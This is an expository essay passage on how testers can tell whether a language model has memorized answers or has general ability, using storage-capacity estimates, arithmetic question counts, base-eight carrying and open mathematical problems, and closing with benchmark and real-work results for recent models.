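For a language model, a tester can use a much lower storage limit than the capacity of the universe. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much small models could store per parameter (one of the internal numbers that training adjusts). They trained the models on random strings of 64 tokens, each chosen from 2,048 possibilities. Each token takes 11 bits to record, so a whole string takes 704. A model that has memorized a string can predict it, so someone with access to the model could record the string in far fewer bits. The total saving across all the strings shows how much the model has stored.

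As the researchers added strings, the total rose, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. Other methods give lower figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) estimates 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found about 0.8 in a test with random labels.

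The table estimates how many parameters a model would need to store every answer to a test, assuming each parameter stores 3.6 bits. It counts 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 as the same question.

| Test | Different questions | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Weekday of any date in the 400-year calendar cycle | 146,097 | 110,000 |
| Sum of two three-digit numbers | 500,000 | 1.5 million |
| Sum of two five-digit numbers | 5 billion | 24 billion |
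| Sum of two six-digit numbers | 500 billion | 2.9 trillion |
| Sum of two ten-digit numbers | 5 × 10^19 | 5 × 10^20 |
| Sum of twenty ten-digit numbers | 4 × 10^181 | 4 × 10^182 |

The largest model of published size examined in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters. It could store every sum of two five-digit numbers in less than 2% of its capacity, so a perfect score on those sums would not rule out memorization. With six-digit numbers, it could store a little over half of the sums if it stored nothing else. The chance that it had stored the answers to all 20 questions in a random test would then be about 1 in 120,000.

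With ten-digit numbers, the model could store only about 1 in 300 million of the answers, so a handful of correct answers to random questions would show that it had not simply stored them. Sums of two ten-digit numbers are therefore hard enough for a language model of this size, although Levesque thought they were too easy to prove that someone could add, because a purpose-built device might store them all.

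The figure of 3.6 bits comes from models with at most 20 million parameters, and the largest model in Li's study is 80,000 times bigger. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure. If that model uses 16-bit parameters, each can store at most 16 bits. Even at that limit, the model could hold only 1 in 66 million of the ten-digit sums. The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, but a model 100 times larger would still hold fewer than 1 in 600,000.

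The amount of training text also limits how many sums a model could have memorized. Morris and colleagues mention a model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If that text had contained only ten-digit sums, at about 15 tokens each, the model would have seen a trillion of them, or 1 in 50 million of all possible ten-digit sums.

These limits apply only to what is inside the model, so the tester has to turn off any tools, as with calendar questions.

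### Patterns that answer endless questions

The number of possible lists rules out verbatim recall of the answers, but not the use of a template or procedure. Levesque's pamphlet contains only 100 sums to memorize and a few instructions, yet they are enough to add up any of the 10^200 lists. The man who follows it is in the same position as the schoolgirl who can name the weekday of any date but doesn't know why her steps work.

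A memorized template can also answer an enormous number of questions. If the baker's trays, rolls and sales can each be any ten-digit number, the problem has about 10^30 versions, and the pupil who always multiplies the first two numbers and subtracts the third will get them all right. A large number of possible questions therefore rules out memorizing the separate answers, but not memorizing a pattern they share. Morris and colleagues used random strings because such strings share no pattern.

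They also trained models on ordinary text, which is full of patterns. A model got worse at predicting new text as the amount of training text approached its capacity, then quickly improved once the text exceeded that capacity. One explanation is that a model with no room left for separate examples has to store what they have in common. If so, limited memory can push a model towards general methods, but those methods could still be templates or procedures.

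To find out whether someone understands carrying, a tester could ask for 57 + 3 in base eight, which has only the digits 0 to 7, so the number after 7 is written 10. The correct answer is 62, but someone who follows Levesque's pamphlet will say 60, because its table is for ordinary numbers. A person who knows why we carry at ten can work out that we should now carry at eight. Many textbooks teach base eight, though, so a model may have learned a separate procedure for it. The tester could make up a less familiar system, but she can't show by counting possible questions that she has thought of every procedure a model might know.

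### Problems that nobody had solved

A system tested on an unsolved problem can't have memorized the answer, because no training text can contain a solution that nobody has found.

Mathematicians now use language models to improve proofs and find new lemmas, smaller results that serve as steps in a proof. They have also solved open problems with the models' help. Nobody, including the tester, knows the answer to an open problem in advance, so someone has to check what the model produces.

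Before a tester counts a model's solution to an open problem as evidence of ability, she has to rule out memorization and brute-force search. A problem can stay on a list of open problems because whoever keeps the list missed an old paper that solves it, and the model may have trained on that paper. A computer can also find some answers by trying billions of possibilities, which takes no understanding of the subject. For instance, if a conjecture says that no whole number has a certain property, a program may find an exception by testing one number after another.

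A solution that passes both checks can't be verbatim recall. The model surely used methods from its training text, as mathematicians use methods from books and papers. But if many mathematicians knew those methods and still had not solved the problem, finding a working combination of them is strong evidence of flexible mathematical ability, well beyond filling in a stored pattern.

It is harder to say how much of that ability is the model's own. A mathematician guiding the work may rule out many approaches that would have failed, so a joint solution doesn't show that the model would have succeeded without help. A computer check can confirm that the steps are correct, but it doesn't show whether the model could explain why the argument works. A tester could remove one of the proof's assumptions and ask the model which step fails first and whether a weaker result can still be proved. She would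 have to ask soon, because later models will train on the published proof and discussion of it.

A model's success in mathematics also doesn't show how well it does other work. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of an index from the research group Epoch AI. It scored 164 on the software part, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 167.

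The contrast is greater when Epoch AI tests models on its own work, which includes graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the models by the standards they apply to people. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the two leading models averaged 65%. A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six models, including newer ones. None met the standard for an employee, not even the two that lead Epoch AI's index.

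A model can fall short of that standard without having relied on memory, since good research takes judgment and care as well as new ideas. Planning a research project also requires deciding which question is worth asking. No program can check that choice, whereas a theorem has a precise statement and a proof that a computer can often check.
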